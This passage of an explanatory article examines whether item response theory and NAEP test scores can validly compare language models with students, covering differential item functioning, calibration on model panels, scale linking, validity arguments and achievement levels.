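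*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the same chemistry test and a 40-item version of the entrance exam section. The study added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 to the three older chatbots, with 20 runs of each. The regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items, four favoring the chatbots and six favoring the students, and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items.

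The chemistry results show the pattern from the two-item example in real data. Students got 92 percent right on item 6 and 37 percent on item 19, while the chatbots got 48 and 80 percent. The overall averages were close, at 71 percent for students and 76 percent for the chatbots, but that doesn't mean the two groups had similar skills. Across the 22 items, their success rates correlate at about −0.07, so knowing which questions students found hard would not have helped a researcher predict where the chatbots failed.

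Two chemistry specialists examined the flagged items. The chatbots did well where students tend to hold a misconception, such as thinking that table salt consists of atoms, and where the answer follows from fixed rules. They did badly on incomplete diagrams of particles, subtle wording and long calculations. These patterns are a plausible explanation for the flags, but the specialists knew in advance which group each item favored and did not examine unflagged items for comparison. The prompt also told the chatbots to return only final answers for the whole test, which may have hurt them on the long calculations.

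To see how often the method raises false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. The regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any of the 50 runs. In chemistry, it repeatedly flagged three items that barely separate strong students from weak ones, including one of the ten it had flagged for chatbots. The researchers therefore recommend testing only items that correlate at 0.2 or more with the rest of the test. (They also ran the older Mantel–Haenszel test, but its direction labels appear to be reversed. It lists item 6 as favoring the chatbots.)

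This control does not account for repeated runs, because the randomly chosen students were all different people, whereas the 120 chatbot records came from six models. A fairer control would pick six students and copy each one's answers 20 times with small changes. It would very likely produce many more false alarms. R is also a problem because it includes the other flagged items. When nearly half of a test works differently for the two groups, "equal ability" has no clear meaning, and some items may look unfair only because of the others.

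DIF can also occur between two sets of model results. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on translated benchmarks with their results in English. On average, 48 percent of the items in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, showed significant DIF, although the mathematics was the same in every language. If translation alone can produce DIF among models, moving from children to models probably does too.

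On NAEP, only a license holder could test models against students in this way, using an open model inside the secure site.

### What a poor fit does to a score

If a language model's answers don't fit the students' curves, every result that depends on those curves becomes less reliable. The main one is θ, along with its standard error and any conversion to the 0–500 scale. Others are predictions about items the language model has not answered and percentiles, including those of Srivatsa and colleagues, whose Rasch model also takes its difficulties from students. A θ that predicts 95 percent correct on easy items is no use if the language model gets 85 percent.

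A language model's count of correct answers can be compared with students' results even if the students' item curves don't fit the model. If a model answered 43 of 54 items correctly and students averaged 50 percent on those items, the model did better on them. The margin of error for similar items also still holds, because it comes from sampling items and not from IRT. But the count depends on the mix of items, and more so when the curves don't fit. On a version of the chemistry test with more diagrams, the chatbots would have scored below the students.

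Moderate misfit does not necessarily rule out estimating θ. A researcher can drop the items that fit worst and estimate θ again. If the score moves by less than its standard error, the misfit probably has little practical effect. If it moves by 20 points, percent correct by content area would be less misleading to report. Dropping items after seeing the answers makes the remaining items appear to fit better than they do, so the report should give both estimates.

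The strongest models of 2026 pose the opposite problem, because they make too few mistakes to test. A model that answers all 200 items correctly fits the students' curves perfectly at a high enough θ, so the absence of misfit on l_z is not evidence that the curves hold for that model. Checking that would require harder items that the model gets wrong more often, and NAEP has few of those.

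## Calibrating questions on models instead of students

If students' item curves don't fit language models, a researcher can estimate new curves from the answers of many models, using the same method as for students. Studies that apply IRT to AI benchmarks usually do this, because few benchmarks come with data on how people answered.

### What difficulty and ability mean on the new scale

When questions are calibrated on models, an item's difficulty describes how hard it is for the models tested. In the chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues studied, students did far better on item 6 than on item 19, while the chatbots did far better on item 19. Calibrating on students and calibrating on chatbots would therefore put the two items in opposite orders of difficulty, each correct for its own group.

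The meaning of θ changes too. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) calibrated MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It set zero at the average of the models on a public leaderboard and used those models' standard deviation as the unit. A θ of 1 in high school psychology therefore means one standard deviation above the average leaderboard model, and does not indicate how a high school student would do. Adding a thousand strong models to the reference group would lower every other model's θ, even though those models had not changed.

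Difficulty also depends on how the models had to answer. The median high school mathematics item in that study had a difficulty of 2.3, far above the average model's ability, compared with −0.9 for government and politics. But the records came from models that had to pick an option without first writing out any steps, and the mathematics items would be much easier for models that can.

If the Rasch model fits, any set of models gives the same differences in difficulty between items. *Models*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, shows that under the Rasch model, the odds that model *i* answers an item correctly, divided by the odds for model *k*, equal exp(θᵢ − θₖ), where θ is a model's ability. The item's difficulty cancels out, so any set of items gives the same comparison between models. By the same logic, a model's ability cancels out when two items are compared. The Rasch model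 requires all items to have equally steep curves. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested that requirement on eight safety benchmarks, and all eight failed. When the slopes differ, which of two items is harder can depend on how able the models are.

### Too few test takers

NAEP draws its students by probability sampling, so each student has a known chance of selection and the sample represents a defined population. There is no such population of language models. Researchers test whatever models they can get and afford, usually not many. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used up to 192, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 12 in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. By comparison, *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single state's sixth-grade English test with 600 to 8,000 student answers per item.

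The last column below gives the standard error, in percentage points, for an item that half the test takers get right, assuming the test takers are independent.

| Calibration | Test takers per item | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP, grade 4 mathematics | About 17,000 | About 200 | 0.4 |
| State English test, grade 6 | 600 to 8,000 | 275 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| Takayama and Shimizu | About 6,500 | 14,042 | 0.6 |
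| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Up to 192 | 5,067 | 3.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 41,871 | 14 |

Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same models again adds no test takers. In their simulations, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models.

A panel of models also provides less information than the same number of independent models would. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, and even separately built models learn from much of the same web text. Suppose a panel has 100 models in ten families of ten, and answers to an item correlate at 0.5 within each family. The panel then provides about as much information on that item as 18 independent models.

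Some items also favor particular model families. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such items in five benchmarks by comparing Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models of equal estimated ability. They kept the half of the items with the smallest family effects and used them to rescore models not used in the selection. Overall rankings barely changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. With random sets of items of the same size and similar makeup, 11 to 25 percent did. On the fifth benchmark, selecting items by family effect made no more difference than choosing them at random.

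Testing for such effects requires several models per developer. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) covers 81 models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had the eight models the study required.

High scores cause another problem. If 30 models each get 98 percent of a set of NAEP items right and their mistakes are independent, about 55 percent of the items will have no wrong answers. If the models tend to miss the same items, the share will be higher. An item that every model gets right has no finite difficulty estimate and doesn't help separate the models.

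An item can also separate the models too well. If every model above a certain ability gets it right and every model below gets it wrong, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the item's discrimination has no finite estimate. This is more likely with a small panel of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated two benchmarks separately on two halves of their models and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38 percent on the other. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. Anyone calibrating on a couple of hundred models should probably use such priors too.

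Adding more models would not make every item useful. Takayama and Shimizu used about 6,500 models and still estimated a discrimination of zero for 3,697 MMLU items, about a quarter of the total. Their method did not allow negative values, so this group may include items that better models got wrong more often than weaker ones.

### When the estimates fail

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested IRT on simulated data of this kind under 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, used them to generate answers under three IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values.

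Two of the methods are long established. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the possible abilities of each test taker, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many random samples of plausible parameters. Both could become impractical on large benchmarks. The other two, a neural network and a faster approximation called variational inference, are easier to scale. But they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a normal curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where the models tested often include a cluster of strong ones and a few weak ones.

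*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that thirty test takers were too few in that study to recover item parameters well. Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers check their own calibrations by simulation. The researcher generates new answers from the estimated parameters and abilities, runs the estimation again, and compares the new estimates with the first. If the method can't recover parameters from data that follow the curves exactly, its estimates from real answers deserve little trust. Passing the check shows that there are enough data, but not that the real answers fit the curves, because the simulated answers were generated from those curves.

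Bulut followed this advice before analyzing 166 runs of AI coding agents. In simulated leaderboards of roughly 27 to 54 runs each, the estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96. This is consistent with the warning about 30 test takers because Bulut used a Rasch-type model, which estimates only the difficulty of each question. Estimating discrimination and guessing takes far more data. Even with a correlation of 0.96, the typical error is about 0.4 when difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5.

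Recording the probability that each model gives to the right option can partly make up for having a small panel of models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which started with 100 models scored only as right or wrong, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 scored as right or wrong.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports reliable calibration from as few as two simulated test takers using probabilities. That result depends heavily on the simulation, in which every answer followed the IRT curve with a random error of only about one percentage point. One model's probability then nearly determines an item's difficulty once the model's ability is known. Two real models would also have their own strengths and weaknesses, which would appear in the estimates as properties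 of the items. Probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

### Eleven benchmarks and twelve models

Zhou and colleagues wanted to find out how good popular benchmarks are as tests. They gave 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks to eight strong models and four weaker ones and estimated four parameters per item with a neural network, a method that Jiang and colleagues later included in their simulations. The fourth parameter, *d*, caps the chance of success even for the ablest model:

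P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

No benchmark did well on every measure. Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, ranked first overall but ninth of 11 on *d*. Many items were too easy to separate the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues took unusually high guessing parameters as a sign of contamination and low values of *d* as a sign of badly written questions.

The conclusions about single items are weak. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 patterns of right and wrong answers, so on average more than ten items share each pattern, and the answers give no basis for telling those items apart. The guessing parameter depends mainly on the weak models, and there were four of them. If all four get an item right, they may have seen it in training, or it may just be easy. A low *d* could mean that a question is flawed or that it is very hard. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticizes the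 lack of uncertainty estimates and extends the method to supply them.

Zhou and colleagues checked stability by repeating the estimation on random subsets of items, and the new parameters correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But every run used the same 12 models, so we can't tell from this check whether 12 other models would give similar results. The finding that many items are too easy is safer, since it would also show up in the plain percentages correct.

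They also used the calibration to shorten the test, keeping the 1,000 items that gave the most information about ability. They then compared the resulting ranking of strong models with one based on people's preferences. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings), rose from 0.24 with all the items to 0.90. Those values imply a comparison of seven models, with 8 of the 21 pairs out of order before and 1 after. A random ordering would agree this well only about once in 720 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but seven models are too few to show that the method works in general. With weaker models included, the shorter test corrected just one pair.

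Choosing items by discrimination alone worked badly. The 1,000 most discriminating items separated weak models from strong ones, but the strong models had practically identical scores.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide better evidence for shortening, because they chose items using three-quarters of their models and tested those items on the rest. About ten items, picked one at a time to suit each model, were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks. Shortening matters less for NAEP, where a few hundred short questions take little compute to run. It would also leave fewer items for checking whether the curves fit.

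### Putting students and models on one scale

Calibrating questions on models alone does not place students on the scale. Joint calibration includes both groups, but it needs something to link them. When all the test takers are models, the models themselves can provide the link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes splitting large benchmarks into subsets, calibrating each one separately, and aligning the results using the models that answered all of them. No test taker is both a student and a language model, so the link between these two groups has to come from anchors, which are items that behave alike for both.

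Suppose a researcher has calibrated the same items once on students and once on models. The anchors then give the conversion between the two scales:

b(students) = A × b(models) + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the student scale divided by their standard deviation on the model scale, and B makes the averages match. If the difficulties have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the student scale, and a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the model scale, then A is 1.25 and B is 1.975. The average model, at θ = 0, would be almost two standard deviations above the average student. With the 2019 constants for grade 8 informational reading, that is a score of about 343.

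The researcher can also fit both groups at once, with one set of parameters for each anchor, shared by both groups, and separate sets for students and models on every other item. If all the items had shared parameters, the result would be almost identical to a calibration on students alone, because with 17,000 students and 50 models, the models would supply 0.3 percent of the answers.

Finding good anchors is the hardest part. If every item were half a unit easier for models than their true ability warranted, the calibration would overstate their ability by half a unit, and nothing in the answers would reveal the mistake. The data can show only that some items are out of line with the others, so the researcher has to assume that most items work the same way for models and students. That assumption looks doubtful on the chemistry test, where 10 of the 22 items were flagged. Using more anchors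 makes the calibration more precise. If their difficulties typically miss the conversion line by 0.5, the standard error on the grade 8 scale is about 9 points with five anchors and about 4 with 20.

A joint fit needs each student's answers, so it can't be done with NAEP's published totals. *Do great minds think alike?* had individual answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems, according to Takayama and Shimizu's review of earlier work. The 2005 records in the *NAEP Primer* would allow a small trial of a joint fit on released items.

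Without student records, a researcher can calibrate released items on models and link the results to NCES's published parameters. But NCES releases only about a quarter of the items on each assessment. For the 45 multiple-choice items in grade 8 informational reading, that would leave about 11 possible anchors, before discarding any that behave differently for models than for students. Adding items from other years would help, though some of their parameters may have drifted. The parameters estimated from models would also be imprecise, because strong models get nearly all of these items right.

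### Which calibration to use

Calibrating questions on models is suitable for ranking models but often unnecessary. When every model answers every item, Rasch abilities rank the models in the same order as percent correct. More complex curves may change little. Across Bulut's 166 runs, abilities from the Rasch model correlated at 0.995 with those from an IRT model that let slopes vary. IRT is more useful when models have answered different items. Zheng and Yang's results are a good reason to treat models from different families as tied if they are within a point of each other, whether they are ranked by IRT or percent correct.

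Comparing models with students requires a calibration that includes student responses. NCES's parameters are the practical choice if the model passes the fit checks; otherwise, percent correct is safer. Joint calibration would be better than either if student records and enough sound anchor questions are available, but it requires a license for recent NAEP tests.

Tracking progress requires a fixed scale. If researchers recalibrated every year and set the average model at zero, the average model of 2030 would look no better than that of 2026. Truong and colleagues calibrated the items once and then estimated models' abilities during training. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised ability by about the same amount.

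Researchers can add new items to a fixed scale by testing them on old models. Unlike a student, an open model saved in 2026 will have the same abilities when it answers questions written in 2030. However, the scale is reliable only within the ability range of the models used to build it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a scale may have almost no items near a stronger model's level, and proposes generating harder items and adding them. NAEP's released items are already too easy for the strongest models, so a fixed scale built from them would be better for tracking how small a model can be and still answer them correctly.

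## What a NAEP score says about a model's capability

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Testing specialists therefore do not call a test itself valid or invalid. The National Academies' *Validity of the Achievement Levels* applies this definition to NAEP. For example, strong evidence supports using an average of 237 in fourth-grade mathematics to describe the nation's fourth-graders, but none supports using it to describe one child, even though the items and formulas are the same.

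*What is the right way of assessing AI?*, by the assessment company No More Marking, illustrates the point with a student who saw the exam paper the night before and is disqualified whatever the score. The questions and marking are the same as for everyone else, but the student's answers no longer support the usual conclusion.

The testing profession's rules require anyone who gives scores a new interpretation to supply the evidence for it. Researchers who test language models on NAEP therefore have to supply evidence about the models, because NCES's evidence is about students.

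### From answers to claims

The psychometrician Michael Kane treats validation as a two-step argument in which one states the claims in an interpretation and then evaluates them. His account covers four inferences (scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision), each of which works differently for an eighth-grader and for a model.

A model can lose credit because a program can't read its answer, whereas a student's choice of option C is rarely ambiguous. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that about a fifth asked for at least some answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

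Generalization extends a score from the items on the test to similar items that could have been used instead. NAEP supports this step for students by writing items to a framework. But two items that are interchangeable for students may not be for a model. Models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, while human exams have little reason to ask the same question in several phrasings, as Bean and colleagues point out. They also mention AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. NAEP's no-calculator blocks presumably have the same limitation.

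Extrapolation is the inference from performance on a test to skill outside it. If an eighth-grader can find the main idea of a NAEP passage, her teacher can reasonably expect her to follow a newspaper article, because the two abilities usually develop together in students. The same inference is less safe for a model, whose strengths need not follow the students' pattern, as the chemistry results showed.

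The last inference leads to a decision, and like the others it needs its own evidence, however strong the evidence for the rest. NAEP results inform education policy, and a model's score might persuade a school district to buy a tutoring program. But a good tutor has to notice what a student has misunderstood, and a multiple-choice score is no evidence that the model can do this.

### Four claims about the same score

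Suppose a model does very well on released eighth-grade reading items. The table lists four claims a researcher might make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It solved these items | Saved answers, a checked key, the test settings and no sign of recall | The model can recite the items |
| It would solve similar items | A representative sample, a margin of error, and new or altered items | A clear drop on new or reworded items |
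| It has grade 8 reading skill | Signs that reading produces the right answers | High scores without the passages |
| It can do what students with that skill can do | Direct tests of those tasks | Failure on tasks that such students manage |

Even the weakest claim needs careful wording. The record shows whether a model answered an item correctly, but saying that the model "solved" the item also implies that it did not simply remember a published answer.

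If the model gets 190 of 200 items right, the 95 percent interval for its success rate on items that would have passed the same filters runs from about 91 to 97 percent. This is still a useful claim, and probably the strongest that most studies using NAEP items could defend once they had dealt with contamination.

A claim about reading skill is harder to support, because reading skill is a construct that we can only infer from performance. One control is to give the model the questions without the passages. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 right with the passages and 70 without them. If it still gets those 70 right when it sees the passages, and we ignore lucky guesses, reading could have made a difference on only 30 items. The model got 25 of those 30 right, or 83 percent. General knowledge or an ability to pick the most likely option could account for the other 70 correct answers. Bean and colleagues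 recommend such a baseline whenever a task also draws on abilities that it isn't meant to measure.

They also recommend studying the model's errors. If the model misses questions because it loses track of who is speaking in a story, the errors are failures of reading, which supports interpreting the score as a measure of reading. If it misses them because it mislabels its answers, the test is partly measuring something other than reading.

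Correlations between tests provide another kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions from 1950s psychology. Models' scores on different tests of the same skill should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that skill from others (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, in which each test score combines an unobserved skill with error.

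An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose several dozen models take two reading tests and two mathematics tests. The two tests in each subject correlate at 0.85, and each reading test correlates with each mathematics test at 0.80. If all four tests measure their skills equally well, measurement error multiplies every correlation by 0.85. The correlation between the underlying skills is therefore 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94. The reading tests correlate strongly with each other, but they hardly measure anything that the mathematics tests don't. If the reading and mathematics tests correlated at 0.50 instead, the correlation between the skills would be 0.59, and it would make more sense to speak of a separate reading skill.

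The higher figure is plausible because bigger models tend to do better on everything, so their reading and mathematics scores rise together even if the two depend on different skills. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that the common factor across AI benchmarks may reflect little more than model size and the amount of training data. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing power would help, but comparing only the strongest models would not, because they score too close to NAEP's ceiling for the correlations to be informative.

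The strongest claim someone could make from a NAEP score is that a model also has abilities the test doesn't measure. An eighth-grader who reads well can usually also recall the story a week later, ask about an unfamiliar word and notice that a page is missing. There is little need to test these abilities separately in children, because they mostly accompany the skills NAEP tests, but for a model each would need its own test. Researchers could avoid some of this testing by showing that NAEP scores predict success on such tasks across many models. But if nearly all the strong models of 2026 get almost the same NAEP score, that score can't predict how they differ on other tasks.

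### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues object most strongly to treating a model's score on a human test as evidence of a humanlike trait. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Comparing a model's NAEP score with students' scores requires measurement invariance, and it also requires that the test measure the same trait in both. Even if the item statistics looked similar for students and models, the trait behind the students' scores might have no counterpart in a model, and a new calibration could not fix that.

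Sühr and colleagues' worked example uses a personality questionnaire. On one item, respondents rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the trait open-mindedness explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers to this item. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, treating each run as a respondent, the same trait explained about 6 percent. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

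This is good evidence that the questionnaire does not work for repeated runs of one model, but weaker evidence about differences between models. People's answers vary because people differ in lasting ways, while one model's answers vary mainly because of randomness in how it generates text, so we should expect a poor match. Testing many different models would be a fairer comparison, but the researcher would then have to decide which models make up the population, a question Sühr and colleagues leave open.

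Their argument about rankings applies more directly to school tests. When researchers built new versions of two well-known image-recognition test sets, models ranked in roughly the same order as before, but their accuracy changed a lot. Other research found that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Students and language models learn from very different material, so a model's lead over students on one set of tasks might shrink or reverse on another. This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence comes only from comparisons between models.

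Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized professional exams on similar grounds in 2023, after OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. They argue in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model trained on many similar questions may need only shallow reasoning to pass. They also argue that the exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and underemphasizes practical skills. They would rather test models on the tasks professionals do at work and study how professionals perform with a model's help.

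A later reanalysis by the MIT researcher Eric Martínez supported part of this. He found that GPT-4 did worse on the essays than on the exam as a whole. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he notes that essays are closer to what lawyers do every day. Later models may not share GPT-4's weakness at essays, but their higher scores do not resolve the objection, which concerns what an exam can show.

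How much the objection matters for NAEP depends on the claim drawn from a score. A bar exam is supposed to indicate whether someone is fit to practice law, so the difference between its questions and legal work is a serious problem. NAEP is supposed to measure school mathematics and reading, and its questions are much closer to schoolwork. Solving an eighth-grade percentage problem is much stronger evidence that a model can solve other eighth-grade percentage problems than that it can manage a household budget.

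Sühr and colleagues also worry about misplaced trust. They describe how a federal judge in Wyoming punished three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. The case shows that people trust these systems too much, but not that exam scores were the reason, since the lawyers may never have heard of GPT-4's result.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises an older objection, that developers can see what kinds of problems an intelligence test contains, work out a general solution themselves and write it into a program. A high score then reflects the developers' intelligence. Chollet would keep the methods of psychometrics but use them to build new tests of how well a system learns skills it doesn't yet have. NAEP mostly tests knowledge and skills that students have already learned, so by this standard it is a poor test of general intelligence. That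 doesn't rule out using it to test whether a model can do eighth-grade mathematics.

### The case for them

Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can yield valuable insights, and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and tracking progress. They object to treating the scores as measurements of a trait that people and models share. Using NAEP is therefore justified if its items are a good way to find out which school tasks a model can do, even if the model doesn't read as a child does.

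NAEP's public frameworks define its content and set the weights in advance. By comparison, 78 percent of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About one benchmark in eight took all its items from readily available data, and only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what they intended. These figures are approximate, because most papers were read by only one reviewer, and agreement was only moderate when there were two.

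The weights given to different subjects can determine whether a model's overall score rises or falls. Sühr and colleagues note that 1,763 of MMLU's 14,042 questions are about law and 303 are about chemistry. If a model gained 10 points in law and lost 20 in chemistry, its overall score would rise by about 0.8 points, although nobody decided that law was worth almost six times as much as chemistry. NAEP's balance between algebra and geometry is deliberate, but it reflects what Americans want schools to teach, so it has no special authority as a definition of a machine's mathematical ability.

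NAEP also has a well-defined human reference group, which the GPT-4 bar exam result lacked. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent may have been based on a comparison with people who had already failed the exam at least once. The choice of group can change a percentile substantially. If scores follow a normal curve, a test taker half a standard deviation above the mean scores higher than 69 percent of all test takers but only 38 percent of the above-average ones. Because NAEP samples students from a whole grade, a researcher can't accidentally choose a weak comparison group. Bean and colleagues found that only about a third of benchmark papers had any human baseline.

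Some uses of a model closely resemble the test. A homework helper, for example, has to answer school questions like those in NAEP. A high NAEP score is decent evidence that it will give right answers, but poor evidence that a tutor will understand a student's mistakes, since even models told to imitate students were bad at picking the wrong answers that real students choose. Bean and colleagues drew a similar distinction for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems written for testing AI. They judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, despite likely contamination, but wanted more justification when people interpreted the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

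In their review, however, Bean and colleagues advise researchers to prefer newly built datasets to existing tests such as school exams, because an existing test limits the choice of tasks and is more likely to appear in training data. New questions written to NAEP's frameworks would keep the defined content and reduce the risk of contamination, but they would have no student statistics until somebody tried them on students.

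Some psychologists argue more boldly that if a test isolates an important ability in people, it is a natural place to start looking for that ability in machines. Taylor Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 tests of analogical reasoning, and it outscored a group of undergraduates on some of them. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Webb describes analogy as central to human reasoning and says any machine intelligence would need to demonstrate it.

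Much of the disagreement is about what terms like "grade 8 mathematics" mean. One meaning is the ability to solve a certain range of problems, which a model has if it reliably solves new problems from that range, however it arrives at the answers. Another is the kind of understanding that prepares a child to learn algebra next year, and right answers are not enough to establish that. Teachers rarely have to choose between these meanings, because students usually have both the ability and the understanding or neither.

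Sühr and colleagues favor a definition that makes the second meaning testable. Under it, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This is easier to test in models than in people, because researchers can train one copy of a model on mathematics textbooks, for example, and leave another unchanged. If the trained copy improves on NAEP items and also on written problems, word problems in other formats and explaining students' errors, a general mathematical skill is a good explanation. If only its multiple-choice score goes up, the training probably taught it the format. No published NAEP study described here tried this, but it would be feasible with an open model weak enough to have room for improvement.

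### Basic, Proficient and Advanced

NAEP also describes its results in words, and these descriptions are tempting to use for models. The Governing Board has been developing three achievement levels for each grade since 1990, as the NAEP law directs, according to NAEP's *The Setting of Achievement Levels*. Education Next's *The NAEP Proficiency Myth* explains that the Board thought scale scores meant little to the public. Each level begins at a cut point on the reporting scale, and NCES reports the percentage of students at or above it.

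The cut points depend on human judgment. In 1992, the Board convened panels of teachers, other educators and members of the public to recommend cut points for mathematics and reading. For most items, panelists used a version of the Angoff method. They imagined a student who was only just Proficient, for example, and estimated the chance that such a student would answer each item correctly. Statisticians used the items' curves to convert the averaged estimates into scores, and the Board made the final decision.

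The six multiple-choice items from block R4 show how this conversion works. If the panelists' estimates for the six items add up to 4.5 correct answers, the cut point is the ability at which the six curves also add up to 4.5, which is θ = 0.71, or a score of about 294. If the panelists expect 5 correct answers, the cut point rises to about 311. Raising each item's estimate by roughly eight percentage points therefore raises the cut point by 17 points. More items or panelists would even out random disagreements, but they wouldn't correct the error if the whole panel tends to expect too much or too little.

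The table gives the levels for eighth-grade reading, with definitions condensed from the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading*. The last column applies the 2019 informational constants to the six R4 items and is approximate because the cut points are for the composite reading score.

| Level | Definition | Cut point | Expected % correct on the six items |
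|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Partial mastery of the knowledge and skills needed for proficient work | 243 | 39 |
| Proficient | Solid performance and competency over challenging subject matter | 281 | 66 |
| Advanced | Superior performance | 323 | 87 |

NAEP's Proficient level requires competency over challenging material, including the ability to apply knowledge to real-world situations, so a student can fall short of it while doing ordinary work for the grade. Many people take Proficient to mean "at grade level," but both NCES and the National Assessment Governing Board say that it does not. Chester Finn, who led the panel that adopted the levels in 1992, has openly acknowledged that they are aspirational, according to the children's advocate Bruce Lesley in *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board*. In 2019, the average eighth-grade reading score was 263, which was 18 points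 below Proficient. A model that scored 270 would be above that average but below Proficient, and it would be wrong to report that the model "reads below grade level."

Saying that a model "performs at the Advanced level" adds little to its percentage correct, though it sounds much more impressive. A test taker at the Advanced cut point would get about 87 percent of these six items right, so a model that misses one question in ten could get the same label as a model that misses none. The label also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. For the model that missed only R080008, the 95 percent interval ran from the Basic range to far above the Advanced cut point. A model that got all six items right would be labeled Proficient or Advanced depending on the prior.

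The descriptions attached to the achievement levels also may not fit a model that reaches them. Panelists judged what students at each border could do, and the descriptions summarize abilities that go together in students. Nobody made such judgments about models. A model could pass the Proficient cut point on text-only multiple-choice items without ever having to apply its knowledge to a real situation, which is part of the definition of Proficient. To show that the description fits the model, a researcher would have to test each ability listed in the Board's detailed description for the subject and grade, and include the items with written answers and figures that most studies leave out.
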